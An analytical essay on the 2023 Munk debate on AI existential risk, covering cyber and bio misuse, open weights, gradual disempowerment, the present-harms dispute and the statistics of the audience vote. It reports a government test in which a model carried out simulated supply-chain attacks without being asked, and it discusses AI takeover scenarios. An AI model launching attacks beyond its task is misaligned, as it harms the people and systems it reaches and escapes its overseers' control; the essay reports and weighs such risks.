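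Attackers generally have the advantage when they need only one gap and defenders have to close all of them. Honest people outnumber burglars, but that doesn't help a householder who leaves a window open, because most honest people are securing their own homes. Numbers help more when defenders can share their work. If a programmer finds a flaw in popular software, a single correction can protect everyone who installs it. AI that is good at finding flaws might then favour the defence, as long as defenders use it first and hospitals and water companies install the corrections promptly.

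Speed matters too, and biological threats are harder to counter quickly than software ones. A virus copies itself while people are still developing, testing and manufacturing a vaccine and injecting it into billions of people.

A Con speaker granted on stage that attackers sometimes have the advantage, but saw no reason to think they always would with AI. That is true, but the Pro team needed only one field in which attackers kept the advantage for long enough and could do enough damage.

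LeCun also assumed that the defenders would have a powerful AI they could trust. In *Munk AI debate confusions and possible cruxes*, Byrnes objected that good people can't use good AI to stop bad AI if nobody has worked out how to build the good kind. Bengio thought that AI could help with defence, for example by detecting pathogens and fraud, but only after much more research on making it safe. He was most afraid of a sudden improvement that put one group's system far ahead of all the others for a while, because that group would be holding "something like dynamite". He wanted a committee, not one person, to decide what to ask of such a system first.

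Since the debate, the evidence has changed most on hacking. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that new models were doing better on its hacking tasks than expected from the earlier trend. In September 2026 it reported on its tests of an early version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's anti-hacking filters switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model completed a supply-chain attack without being asked to in 29.2% of the simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A supply-chain attack plants harmful code in software that other people then install.

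OpenAI had reached a similar view of its own product. In February 2026 it first treated a model as "High" risk in hacking, as a precaution, and on 1 September it rated its model Astra "Critical", the highest level in its safety rules. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get access to the model's full abilities.

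These results make it hard to argue that AI adds little to what a hacker can already do. But defenders can use the same skills to find and repair weaknesses before anyone exploits them, so the attackers won't necessarily win. And a cyberattack would have to do far more than shut down a country's power grid to count as existential, since people can rebuild a grid.

### What was already online

Mitchell told Griffiths that the bad-actor scenario was the only plausible route to an existential catastrophe, though she didn't believe in it either. She wanted to know what AI would add to the dangerous technologies people already had. On stage she argued that a terrorist group could carry out a devastating attack with or without AI, because instructions for making weapons were already online.

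People who have instructions may still be unable to follow them, so an AI system might matter less for the facts it supplies than for its answers when something goes wrong. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a test of this, the only randomised trial of its kind so far. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of tasks relevant to work with viruses. Some could use language models and others had only the internet. Few people in either group completed the core tasks, and there was no significant difference between the groups, though those with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks.

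This trial is good evidence for Mitchell, and better than anything either side had in 2023, because it measured what people could do at a laboratory bench rather than how well a model answers exam questions. But a trial of that size could easily miss a modest benefit. It also used models from mid-2025, and nobody has published a similar trial with the much stronger models of 2026.

People with money and expertise may be a greater worry than beginners. Anthropic said in its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that without safeguards Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. If AI mainly helps such people, Bengio's argument from 100 million users is much weaker, because few of those users could do much with the help. But those few are more dangerous.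 Tegmark praised biologists for getting biological weapons banned in the 1970s, but the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme.

Developers' decisions about thresholds are weaker evidence than a trial, since each company writes the threshold, runs the tests and sells the model. Mitchell told Griffiths that calling your AI powerful enough to destroy humanity is "great marketing". But a company that withholds its product's most powerful features gives up sales, so OpenAI's decision about Astra is harder to dismiss as marketing.

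Mitchell also replied that society is resilient. She told Griffiths that complex systems can be fragile, but that our institutions and technologies also form layers that protect us against a sudden shock. In her opening statement, she said that to destroy humanity, an attack would have to get through all of these layers, which would take a series of highly improbable events.

If an attacker has to overcome six independent obstacles, with a 10% chance at each, the chance of overcoming all six is 0.1^6, or one in a million. This is Mitchell's point, and it explains why so many terrible plans fail. But if AI doubled the attacker's chance at each obstacle, the overall chance would rise to 0.2^6, or 64 in a million, even though no single obstacle had become easy. If defenders then used AI to halve the attacker's chance at each obstacle, the overall chance would return to one in a million.

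The layers of defence may also fail together. A severe pandemic would weaken hospitals, policing and the food supply at the same time by keeping nurses, police officers and lorry drivers at home. Even so, Mitchell's argument is strong against the resolution itself, because killing a great many people is much easier than killing everyone or preventing the survivors from ever recovering, and few attackers would want to do either.

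In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor propose resilience as a policy. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster, so they would put most of the protection outside the model, for example in the filters that check incoming mail. This works well for fraud, because a filter that misses one message can still catch the next, but it is less reassuring for a danger that society has to stop the first time.

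### The quarrel over open models

LeCun wanted AI to be open. In his opening statement, he compared future AI systems to Wikipedia, which people trust because many volunteers write and check it. If everyone is going to get their knowledge through AI, he argued, a few companies shouldn't control it in private. He thought openness would bring a new era of enlightenment.

Opening a language model usually means publishing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model, study it or train it further. Tegmark had just warned the audience about people misusing open-source superhuman AI, and Bengio shared his worry.

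The comparison with Wikipedia works well for trust, because outsiders can examine an open model for bias or hidden faults, while users of a closed model have to take the company's word for much of this. It works less well for safety. If someone vandalises a Wikipedia article, another volunteer restores it for every reader. But nobody can repair or recall the copies of a model that people have already downloaded, and a malicious user can train the safeguards out of their copy.

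LeCun's position on openness is also hard to reconcile with his reply about defenders. If the best models are open, attackers can download them too, and defenders can't count on having more powerful AI. They would still have more staff and computing power, which might be enough. With Astra, OpenAI tried to preserve defenders' advantage in AI by restricting access, the opposite of what LeCun recommended.

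Bengio's view of open weights has been less one-sided than the Toronto exchange might suggest. In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said that they speed up research, including his own group's safety work, and spread power more widely. But he also said that once models have dangerous capabilities, nobody can stop bad actors from using them, because a user can delete the safety code. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio (2024) therefore rejected open-sourcing as a solution for AI that matches human abilities across the board.

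Meta went on to do much of what LeCun wanted. Less than four weeks after the debate, it released Llama 2, whose weights most people and companies could download and use for free, and larger open models followed. None of them led to a catastrophe, which supports LeCun's view for models of that strength but is little evidence about superhuman ones.

Meta became more cautious. In a July 2025 letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. Meta still released another open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, in August 2026 (*Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched*, Hindustan Times, 2026). A month later, Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns (*Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, ETV Bharat, 2026).

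*Munk Debate on AI* suggests that a better resolution would have been whether researchers should open-source the most advanced models. It would certainly have been clearer, since LeCun and Bengio could have agreed on the facts about today's models and still disagreed about what to publish.

### From firms to armies to governments

Tegmark thought the most obvious danger was that AI would outcompete people, and that this was "remarkably little discussed". He laid out the steps to Griffiths and again in his opening statement. Superhuman AI is by definition better than people at every job, so companies that replace their workers with it will outcompete those that don't. Letting AI make decisions will bring the same advantage, so companies with AI chief executives will beat those with human ones, armies with AI generals will defeat armies without them, and countries with AI governments will overtake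 the rest. People will then be neither in control nor needed. Tegmark called losing control the first step towards a species going extinct.

People could gradually lose control to AI without anyone wanting it to happen. Suppose firms run by people and firms run by AI each have half of a market, and the AI-run firms' sales grow 10% a year faster. After 20 years, the AI-run firms will have about 87% of the market, even if every customer and shareholder would rather have kept people in charge.

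With an advantage of only 1% a year, the AI-run firms would have 55%. The Con team disputed the size of the advantage. One of its speakers said it wasn't clear that companies using AI would always do better, because AI has limits. Mitchell also doubted that AI would replace people in all kinds of work any time soon. This is a sound objection to a forecast for the next few years, but it doesn't address Tegmark's argument, because he assumes that superhuman AI exists.

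Tegmark's argument is weaker where he moved from companies to countries as though competition put equal pressure on both. A badly run company may go bankrupt within a year, but a country can survive generations of bad government, and armies are tested only occasionally. A government can also set the rules under which its companies compete.

The claim that people would die out if they lost control to AI also needs a separate argument. People could lose their jobs and influence and still live comfortably, although a permanent loss of control that left them much worse off could still count as existential.

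### Are calculators a fair comparison?

Griffiths described the worry to the debaters as a world in which "everything is decided for us but not by us". The Con team replied that people had once feared writing would ruin their memories and calculators would ruin their ability to reason, but they had adapted and gone on to do more than before. LeCun seems to have added the example of the printing press and argued that AI would likewise make people smarter.

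A calculator does the sum, but a person decides which sum to do and how to use the answer. Most present uses of AI are still like this, and for them the comparison is fair. Tegmark replied that superhuman AI would be different in kind. When machines became stronger than people during the Industrial Revolution, people moved from physical to mental work. If machines were better at both, it is hard to see what work people would move to.

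Whether people can take back a decision is a better test of control than whether they have delegated it to AI. A shopkeeper who lets software order his stock can turn it off tomorrow and perhaps lose a little money. But a general who lets software make decisions because his enemy's missiles choose their own targets within seconds can't go back to asking a human officer without risking defeat.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, develops Tegmark's idea much further. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need them. Firms need workers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve people, even if no machine ever rebels. The paper compares this with countries funded by oil, whose rulers can neglect their citizens because they don't rely on taxing them.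 It also argues that people couldn't simply use one institution to correct another, because companies enriched by AI could use their money to influence the state. This partly addresses the weak step in Tegmark's argument.

Critics reply that a gradual loss of control is hard to reconcile with AI that really obeys. People could ask their own systems to warn them when they were losing influence and tell them how to stop it. They would also still own companies and could live on the profits. This objection is serious and probably rules out a version in which everyone loses power without noticing. It is less convincing where people see the danger but would be at a disadvantage if they acted alone, like the general with the slow missiles. Many people also own very little, so they could not live on profits.

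Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the process would get so far. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, because organisations change slowly. They also expect much of people's work to consist of supervising AI. Companies would have a good reason to keep that supervision, since a system nobody controls is bad for business. Their account describes the present better than Tegmark's chain does. But if a human supervisor slowed a machine down and rarely improved its decisions, competition would put pressure on companies to remove the supervisor.

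People can keep their political influence through the vote even when employers no longer need them, as pensioners do. But election results count because officials, police officers and soldiers carry them out, and those people can refuse an unlawful order. A ruler with a perfectly obedient machine army would no longer have to worry about soldiers refusing to fire. Bengio warned in 2024 that even if someone learned how to control superhuman AI, there would still be no institutions to stop a government from using it to oppress its people.

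## Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Mitchell thought that warning the public about extinction was itself harmful. According to Video Highlight, she said in her opening statement that calling AI an existential threat misleads people about what current systems can do and draws attention away from disinformation and lost jobs. She also said that people frightened by speculation might restrict AI and lose its benefits in science, healthcare and education. She returned to the argument in her closing statement.

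In her interview with The Hub, Mitchell had also called such warnings "great marketing", and she agreed with Griffiths that some AI researchers have an inflated sense of what they are doing. She said that people want to believe their work affects the world, and that some may come to believe their own speculations too strongly. She doesn't seem to have made the marketing point on stage.

Others had been making the same complaint for weeks. In early May, Fortune (2023) reported a worry that hype about superhuman machines was distracting from efforts to put practical safeguards on existing AI products, most of which were unregulated. The critics in the article included Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team. She is not Melanie Mitchell, who debated in Toronto.

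### Harms that had already happened

Software that analyzes faces illustrates the case for attending to present harms. The computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software that classifies faces as male or female. It was wrong about darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time and about white men 0.8% of the time, according to Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023). Police forces use related software to identify suspects. In Detroit, officers arrested Porcha Woodruff for robbery after a false match and held her for 11 hours when she was eight months pregnant.

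Gebru later co-led Google's Ethical AI group and helped write a paper on the dangers of large language models. Its concern was that models trained on sites such as Reddit would reproduce the prejudices they found there. Other researchers had asked GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to continue the words "the white man worked as", and it produced a list that included a judge and a president. For "the Black man worked as", it wrote "a pimp for 15 years". Gebru lost her job in 2020 after a dispute with Google over the paper. (Google says she resigned.)

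Present harms can be established without a forecast. Mitchell could point to people AI had already hurt, while Bengio and Tegmark were asking the audience to worry about a machine that didn't exist.

### What Hinton said about Gebru

In her closing statement, Mitchell cited a remark by Geoffrey Hinton as an example. According to Video Highlight, she said he had played down misinformation and bias in favour of the idea that AI would surpass people and take over. She was evidently thinking of his interview on CNN's *The Lead with Jake Tapper* on 2 May 2023. Rolling Stone India quotes him as saying that Gebru's concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as the prospect of machines outsmarting people and seizing control.

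Hinton's remark to CNN was a fairly dismissive comparison, but he didn't say that bias was unimportant. In a PBS interview after he left Google, he listed fake news, polarisation, unemployment, bias and discrimination among the risks of AI. He said many other people were already talking about those, and he wanted to talk about a different one. When Rolling Stone later asked whether he stood by the CNN remark, he said that being replaced as the most intelligent species was the more serious threat to humanity, but that bias and discrimination "need to be confronted urgently". That answer appeared in August, so Mitchell couldn't have known of it in June.

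She had made the same distinction when she told Griffiths that disinformation and bias were not existential threats. So she and Hinton agreed about which kinds of harm would be existential but disagreed about whether a takeover could happen, and the remark doesn't help settle that question.

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, which runs a private messaging service, rejected the distinction between present harms and existential ones. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she called it stunning that anyone would say the present harms weren't existential. She took Hinton's remark to mean "Those aren't existential to me". She is right in the sense that an arrest or a refused benefit can wreck a person's life, but the audience in Toronto was voting on the survival and future of humanity as a whole.

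Whittaker also resented that Hinton had not supported colleagues who took risks to speak out at Google. Hinton told Rolling Stone that he had kept quiet about Gebru's firing because people he trusted disagreed about it. His silence may be a reason to think less of him, but it isn't evidence about superhuman AI.

### A threat can be real and still a bad thing to talk about

Mitchell claimed that AI doesn't threaten humanity's existence. She also thought that debating the threat had bad effects, and that disinformation and bias deserved the attention instead. Any of these claims could be true without the others. For example, a doctor might be right that telling a patient about his tumour before his daughter's wedding would spoil the day, even though the tumour is real.

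In his post about the debate, Steven Byrnes objected that Mitchell's argument assumed the resolution was false when it was supposed to show this. If AI has a better than 10% chance of causing human extinction within 50 years, as he believed, then he argued that it deserves attention even if it takes some away from other serious problems. If the chance is vanishingly small, there is no reason to think about it, so one has to estimate the chance first. He also complained that by Mitchell's logic everything distracts from everything else, so climate change would be a distraction from obesity.

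The marketing point fails in the same way, though not completely. A company may profit from saying something true. But Sam Altman had a product to sell, so a voter who was impressed when he signed the statement on extinction should perhaps have been less impressed. This doesn't discredit Hinton, who had quit his job at Google, or Bengio, who was a professor. Researchers' wish to feel important could bias them in either direction, because few people want to believe that their life's work endangers everyone.

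A good reply on Mitchell's behalf is that she had already given separate reasons for thinking the threat unfounded, such as the lack of evidence and the resilience of society. If those reasons are sound, she was entitled to tell the audience what harm the mistake was doing. On this reading, the distraction argument is meant to explain why it matters that people believe the resolution, not to prove it false.

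She could also have said that a problem's size alone doesn't determine its priority, because some problems are much easier to act on. Suppose a parliamentary committee has time for one inquiry. An inquiry into police use of facial recognition would lead to a law that prevents 200 wrongful arrests. An inquiry into superhuman AI might lead to nothing, because nobody yet knows what the law should say. A member who put the risk of extinction at 10% could then sensibly choose the facial recognition inquiry.

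This does answer Byrnes about priorities, but a very small reduction in the risk of extinction would be enough to reverse the answer. If the second inquiry reduced a 10% risk by a millionth of its size, it would save 800 lives on average out of 8 billion. If the risk were one in a million, the same inquiry would save 0.008 lives. So the committee has to consider Byrnes's question about probability unless its members are confident that they can do nothing useful about extinction. The member who chose facial recognition would still have voted for the resolution in Toronto.

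### Fears about vaccines

Mitchell's comparison between warnings of extinction and baseless calls to restrict vaccines is a good reminder that false alarms can harm people. A child whose parents refuse the measles vaccine may catch measles, and a society that held AI back for no reason could similarly lose whatever it would have gained. One closing speech, apparently hers, cited programs that describe images to blind people and help doctors diagnose disease.

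But we know that the popular fears about vaccines are unfounded because researchers test vaccines on thousands of volunteers, then watch for side effects in the millions who receive them. Nobody has run a trial of superhuman AI. The comparison therefore shows the harm a false alarm would do, but it rests on the assumption that the alarm about AI is false.

The vaccine comparison also supports Tegmark's position, since vaccine makers already have to meet the standard of proof he wanted for AI companies. Parents can ignore the rumours partly because regulators required evidence beyond the manufacturers' assurances.

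How much harm a restriction does depends on what it restricts. The pause that Tegmark had called for applied only to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, so blind people could have kept using the programs they had. A pause would still do harm if it delayed something valuable. If a future AI system would find the cure for a disease that kills 100,000 people a year, a six-month delay would mean 50,000 more deaths. Mitchell was right that a pause has a downside, though someone who thinks it would prevent a catastrophe may accept that.

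### "We can do both"

The obvious answer to the charge of distraction is that people can work on both kinds of harm, and the Pro team gave this answer but didn't press it. According to Video Highlight, one speaker said during the discussion that both the immediate risks and the larger ones needed regulation. In a closing speech, a speaker who was apparently Bengio acknowledged the harms of current AI, then asked the audience to accept that there were existential risks too. Each remark seems to have been no longer than a sentence or two, and neither Pro debater seems to have pointed out that the distraction argument had no bearing on the resolution.

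This was a missed opportunity, especially for Bengio. He had helped create the Montreal Declaration on responsible AI years before he began to worry about extinction, so he could have cited himself as someone who cared about both.

Mitchell could answer that attention and resources are limited, a point that someone on her side, apparently Mitchell herself, had already made to the audience. Time is indeed limited, but some work helps with both present harms and the risk of extinction. Byrnes noted that large trained models are very hard to interpret, which makes it harder to correct a social network's recommendations and would also make it harder to control a dangerous AI. A law that let outside experts inspect and test these models would help with both problems.

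Measures against present harms overlap only partly with measures against extinction. Rolling Stone India describes content moderators in Kenya who watched videos of murders and child abuse so that ChatGPT could learn what to avoid, some of them for as little as $1.32 an hour. Paying these workers properly would not help prevent an AI takeover, nor would they benefit from research on off switches.

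A commenter under Byrnes's post compared the situation to environmental policy in 1990, when people could worry at the same time about the smoke that was already killing their neighbours, 1.5 degrees of warming, and 6 degrees of warming. The comparison is fair, but it shows only that people can worry about several problems at once, not that a government will pay to address them all.

### What the public thinks after reading the headlines

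Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance so that they couldn't choose an analysis to suit the results. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, and then said how worried they were about various dangers.

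The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more throughout. Because this was an experiment, the researchers could attribute the change to the headlines rather than to the kind of person who chooses to read them.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of Mitchell's argument, that people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias. It also partly supports her, since it shows that alarming headlines raise people's fears, whether or not those fears are justified. But months of coverage may affect people differently from a few headlines in a survey.

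The more serious limitation is that participants can tick "very concerned" beside every item on the list. But a legislature has a fixed number of sitting days, an editor has one front page, and a foundation can't give the same million dollars to two causes. If concern about extinction crowds out attention to bias anywhere, it will be in places like these, and a survey of the public can't detect it.

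### Newsrooms, governments and funders

Igor Ryazanov, Carl Öhman and Johanna Björklund analysed 5,846 news articles for *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024). In the six months after ChatGPT's release, attention to AI rose about tenfold and coverage associated it more closely with danger. They also found signs of a shift in the kind of threat AI was thought to pose.

If present harms receive a smaller share of coverage, that could mean talk of extinction distracts from them, or the opposite. Suppose the number of articles about present harms rose from 30 out of 100 to 100 out of 1,000. Their share would have dropped from 30% to 10%, but newspapers would have published more than three times as many of them. Gebru's supporters could point to Hinton's appearance on the front page as a sign of distraction. But Rolling Stone then ran a long article about Gebru and Buolamwini,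 which used the alarm over extinction to introduce its subject.

Governments don't seem to have dropped the subject of present harms either. In May 2023, Fortune reported that the White House had called in the heads of leading AI companies to discuss both near-term and long-term risks. That summer, Buolamwini met privately with President Biden and raised the case of Robert Williams, a Black man whom police had wrongly arrested. In August, the White House supported an event where thousands of people looked for faults in the leading chatbots, including biased answers. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans companies from indiscriminately scraping photographs of faces to build recognition databases and requires developers of the most powerful models to assess large-scale risks.

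None of this shows what governments would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. They might have passed stronger rules on facial recognition, or they might have paid less attention to AI altogether. But the neglect Gebru complained of clearly began before ChatGPT made extinction a common subject in the news. She left Google in 2020, and Elon Musk got rid of Twitter's AI ethics team in 2022, before ChatGPT's release.

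Funders supported work on both present harms and catastrophic risks. In November 2023, ten American foundations committed more than $200 million to work on AI in the public interest, including workers' rights and the protection of democracy. But a month earlier, Brendan Bordelon had reported in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of research on catastrophic risks, was financing fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics told him that this could steer lawmakers towards remote dangers. Advisers have limited time, and work on extinction leaves less of it for problems such as wrongful arrests, so Mitchell's concern is more plausible for these offices than for the public at large. Confirming it would require finding out what the offices would have worked on without the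 fellows.

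## Did the debate change the audience's minds?

Support for the resolution fell from 67% to 64%, so the Con team won under the series' rules. But the organisers took the two votes in different ways, probably from somewhat different groups of people, so a fall this small could have happened even if the debaters had persuaded nobody.

### How the organisers counted

Griffiths polled the audience on the resolution at the start, and 67% voted yes and 33% voted no. He also asked whether they might change their minds during the evening, and 92% said they might. He later called this figure extraordinary and possibly a record for the series, according to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*.

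According to Video Highlight, Griffiths advised people to vote over their phones' mobile connections because the hall's Wi-Fi might not cope. The closing vote failed, although the opening one had worked. He reminded the audience of the 67% and asked those in favour to raise their hands, but apparently couldn't see a clear majority either way. He called the debate a draw for the time being and promised to email all ticket buyers a ballot within 24 hours.

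Electronic voting had also gone wrong at an earlier Munk debate. In November 2018, Steve Bannon, formerly Donald Trump's chief strategist, debated the writer David Frum on whether the future of Western politics was populist. Afterwards, the screen showed the answers to the earlier question about being open to changing one's mind instead of the closing vote, which made it look as if Bannon had won over much of the audience (CTV News, *Technical error blamed for wrong results at controversial Toronto Munk debate*). The real closing vote was 28% in favour, the same as at the start. Griffiths told HuffPost Canada (2018) that the organisers had always used paper ballots until that night.

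The 2023 result also appeared in more than one version. When von Wendt skipped to the end of the video, he found a closing vote of 61% to 39%, a fall of 6 points rather than the official 3. The 2018 mistake can't explain this, because the answers about openness were 92% to 8%. The figure may have been an early count of the emailed ballots, though that is only a guess. If half the ballots had arrived by then, the other half would have had to be 67% in favour to bring the total up to 64%, which is the same level of support as in the hall at the start.

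A commenter under von Wendt's essay later copied the final figures of 64% to 36% from the organisers' page, but gave the Con team's gain as 4%. Global Nerdy also has 4%, while Munk Debates now gives 3%. Rounding could explain the discrepancy. For example, 67.4% and 63.5% are 3.9 points apart, but they round to 67% and 64%, which are 3 points apart.

The number of people who returned the emailed ballot is unknown. Roy Thomson Hall seats about 2,600, so the number can't have been much higher than that and was probably far lower. The organisers also promised the ballot to ticket buyers, not to everyone who had been in the hall. If one person bought tickets for a group of four, all four could vote at the start, but perhaps only the buyer could vote at the end.

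Von Wendt suspected that the true shift was much larger than 3 points. He counted the raised hands among the people visible behind the stage in the video and got almost a tie. If the whole hall had been evenly split, supporters would have had to return the ballot at about 1.8 times the rate of opponents to produce 64% support, for example 45% against 25%. His count is weak evidence for such a large difference, because the people behind the stage were only a small part of the audience and there is no particular reason to think they were typical.

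### How many people changed sides?

In its announcement of 28 June, Munk Debates wrote that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions. But the votes show only the net change, because switches in opposite directions cancel. If 10 people move from yes to no and 7 move from no to yes, 17 people have changed sides, but the yes side has lost only 3 votes.

Suppose the same people voted both times. Let *a* be the percentage of the audience who switched from yes to no, and *b* the percentage who switched from no to yes:

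67 − a + b = 64, so a = b + 3

If nobody switched to yes, 3% of the audience changed sides. If all of the original opponents switched to yes, then 36% of the audience switched to no, and 69% changed sides in total. The published figures fit any total in between. 69% is implausible, but 10% or even 20% wouldn't be surprising in an audience where nearly everyone claimed to be open to persuasion.

A yes-or-no ballot also doesn't show whether people became less sure without changing sides. Someone who was 95% sure that AI posed an existential threat before the debate and 55% sure afterward would have voted yes both times.

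### Losing 3 points without losing an argument

Imagine that 2,000 people voted at the start, 1,340 for the resolution and 660 against, and that all of them kept their opinions. The next day 35% of the supporters and 40% of the opponents return their ballots:

yes: 1,340 × 0.35 = 469

no: 660 × 0.40 = 264

support: 469 / (469 + 264) = 64%

This is the official result, although nobody in the example has changed their mind. Such a gap in response rates is plausible, because opponents had heard that they were outnumbered two to one and knew that a small shift would win them the debate, so they may have been slightly keener to reply. A gap in the other direction is just as plausible. If 40% of supporters and 35% of opponents replied, support had really fallen to about 61%, and the official figure understates the Con team's success.

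People may also change their answers for no good reason. Someone with no firm opinion, who has to choose between yes and no, might choose one on Thursday evening and the other on Friday. Suppose all 2,000 vote again, and 9% of each side do this:

yes to no: 1,340 × 0.09 ≈ 121

no to yes: 660 × 0.09 ≈ 59

support: (1,340 − 121 + 59) / 2,000 ≈ 64%

The Pro team loses twice as many people as it gains because it started with twice as many supporters as the Con team. About 180 people, or 9% of the audience, have changed sides, three times the organisers' figure.

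The result would be the same if all 180 had switched because of what they heard. Each team would have persuaded 9% of the people who disagreed with it, making the two equally persuasive by that measure, but the Con team would still have won by 3 points. To keep its 67%, the Pro team had to persuade about twice as large a share of its opponents in the audience as the Con team did.

One of von Wendt's commenters gave a reason to think many opinions in the hall were weak. He wondered whether the 67% had much to do with AI, or whether people would have answered about the same for gene editing, nanotechnology or any other new technology that sounded scary. He also guessed that people without a strong opinion drift towards fifty-fifty when they hear two equally clever-sounding pairs disagree. If he is right, the debate affected people mainly by making them less sure, which would hurt whichever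 side began with a majority.

### Why a margin of error doesn't settle it

Von Wendt thought the difference could well be a random error, and a commenter asked whether it was within the margin of error. For a random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* say yes, the usual 95% margin is:

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With the 733 ballots from the first calculation above and 64% in favour, the margin of error is about 3.5 points. A reader might conclude that the 3-point fall could be chance and that more ballots would have settled the question.

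But the formula applies only when a pollster has picked people at random from a much larger population. In Toronto the organisers invited every ticket buyer, and each buyer chose whether to answer. If all of them had answered, there would have been no sampling error. If supporters and opponents answer at different rates, collecting more ballots doesn't remove the resulting error. With the same response rates of 35% and 40% in a stadium of 200,000 people, the result would still be 3 points off, but the formula would give a margin of only about a third of a point.

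Ruling out chance wouldn't show that the debate was persuasive either. When 9% of each side switched, 121 people went one way and 59 the other, and 180 coin tosses would almost never split that unevenly. The imbalance is statistically significant, but it arose entirely because one side was larger to begin with.

The Soho Forum, a debating series in New York, has a better procedure. Epstein explains in *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results* that it automatically excludes anyone who doesn't vote both times. If the organisers in Toronto had been able to match ballots this way, they would have found that the 733 people in the example were 64% in favour from the start, and would have recorded no swing. They could also have counted how many people switched sides in each direction.

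Matching ballots doesn't stop people from lying. Epstein points out that someone can vote for the side he disagrees with at the start, then vote sincerely at the end and appear to have been won over. Sixty people doing this for the Con team in an audience of 2,000 would have been enough to produce the whole swing. Epstein believes that most voters are sincere and that the cheats on each side tend to cancel out, but partly because of the cheats, he regards any win by less than 5% as a tie.

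His 5% is a rule of thumb, but it suits the Toronto vote better than a margin of error because he chose it to allow for dishonest voting as well as chance. By his standard, the debate was a draw, as Griffiths said that night.

### Other Munk debates

The 3-point swing was smaller than usual for the series, but not rare. In the 26 earlier debates that ended with a vote on a motion, the median swing was 6 points, and 11 of them had a swing of 3 or less.

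The previous Munk debate had gone very differently. In November 2022, the journalists Matt Taibbi and Douglas Murray argued that people shouldn't trust the mainstream media, against Malcolm Gladwell of *The New Yorker* and Michelle Goldberg of *The New York Times*. The Hub reported that support for the motion rose from 48% to 67%, and Munk Debates' *Mainstream Media Debate* gives the same 19-point swing.

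Two earlier Munk debates had larger swings than this one: 28 points in 2013, on whether men are obsolete, and 22 points in 2016, on refugees. Taibbi (2022), in *Mainstream Media Slain in Canada*, nevertheless called this the most decisive win in the history of the series. A year later he put the shift at 39%, apparently by dividing the 19-point gain by the initial 48%. By the same method, the Con team's 3-point gain in the AI debate, from 33% to 36%, would be 9%.

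It is very hard to explain the media vote without persuasion. If the same share of each side switched at random, support would move towards 50%, and it would cross to the other side only if more than half of each side switched. Uneven turnout alone could explain the rise from 48% to 67% only if supporters had been 2.2 times as likely as opponents to cast the second vote. In the AI debate, opponents needed to be only 1.14 times as likely as supporters to do so for turnout to explain the result. Taibbi describes the first media vote as one of "attendees and listeners", so people outside the hall may have taken part. But a difference of 19 points is too large to attribute to this without evidence, and the most likely explanation is that a Munk audience can change its mind in an evening.

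Bannon's debate and the September 2016 debate on whether Trump could make America great again are useful comparisons because both began with a large majority against the motion. The last column of the table shows what the closing vote would have been if 9% of each side had switched, as in the calculation above.

| Motion | In favour before | In favour after | After, if 9% of each side had switched |
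|---|---|---|---|
| Trump can make America great again (2016) | 14% | 20% | 20% |
| The future of Western politics is populist (2018) | 28% | 28% | 32% |
| Don't trust mainstream media (2022) | 48% | 67% | 48% |
| AI poses an existential threat (2023) | 67% | 64% | 64% |

The Trump and AI votes are almost exactly what we would expect if the same share of each side had switched. The pro-Trump side won its debate by 6 points, even though 80% of the audience still disagreed with it at the end. Munk Debates' *U.S. Election Debate* gives the opening vote as 14% to 83%. The remaining 3% were presumably undecided, so up to half of the winners' gain could have come from people who had not taken a side. The swing in each debate gives little reason to think that the winners had better arguments.

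But equal switching can't be the whole explanation, because it would have given Bannon 4 points and he gained none. Perhaps fewer people switched that night. Or perhaps Frum was more persuasive, which offset the disadvantage of starting with 72%. In that case, the draw recorded in Munk Debates' *The Rise of Populism Debate* (2018) was a modest victory for him.

On Econlib, a debater who had just won a debate on immigration made the same complaint about these votes. He called the method "deeply flawed" and said that you can't lose if you defend a position nobody agrees with at the start. He cited the economist Robin Hanson, who found that defending an initially unpopular position is one of the strongest predictors of winning. LeCun and Mitchell defended the initially unpopular position in Toronto.

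He also quotes another economist, Alex Tabarrok, who noticed that the number of undecided voters always falls in such debates, usually by a lot. In the AI debate, the 67% and 33% add up to the whole vote, so nobody was counted as undecided. People who would have chosen "undecided" had to vote yes or no, or not vote, and some of them may have switched later.

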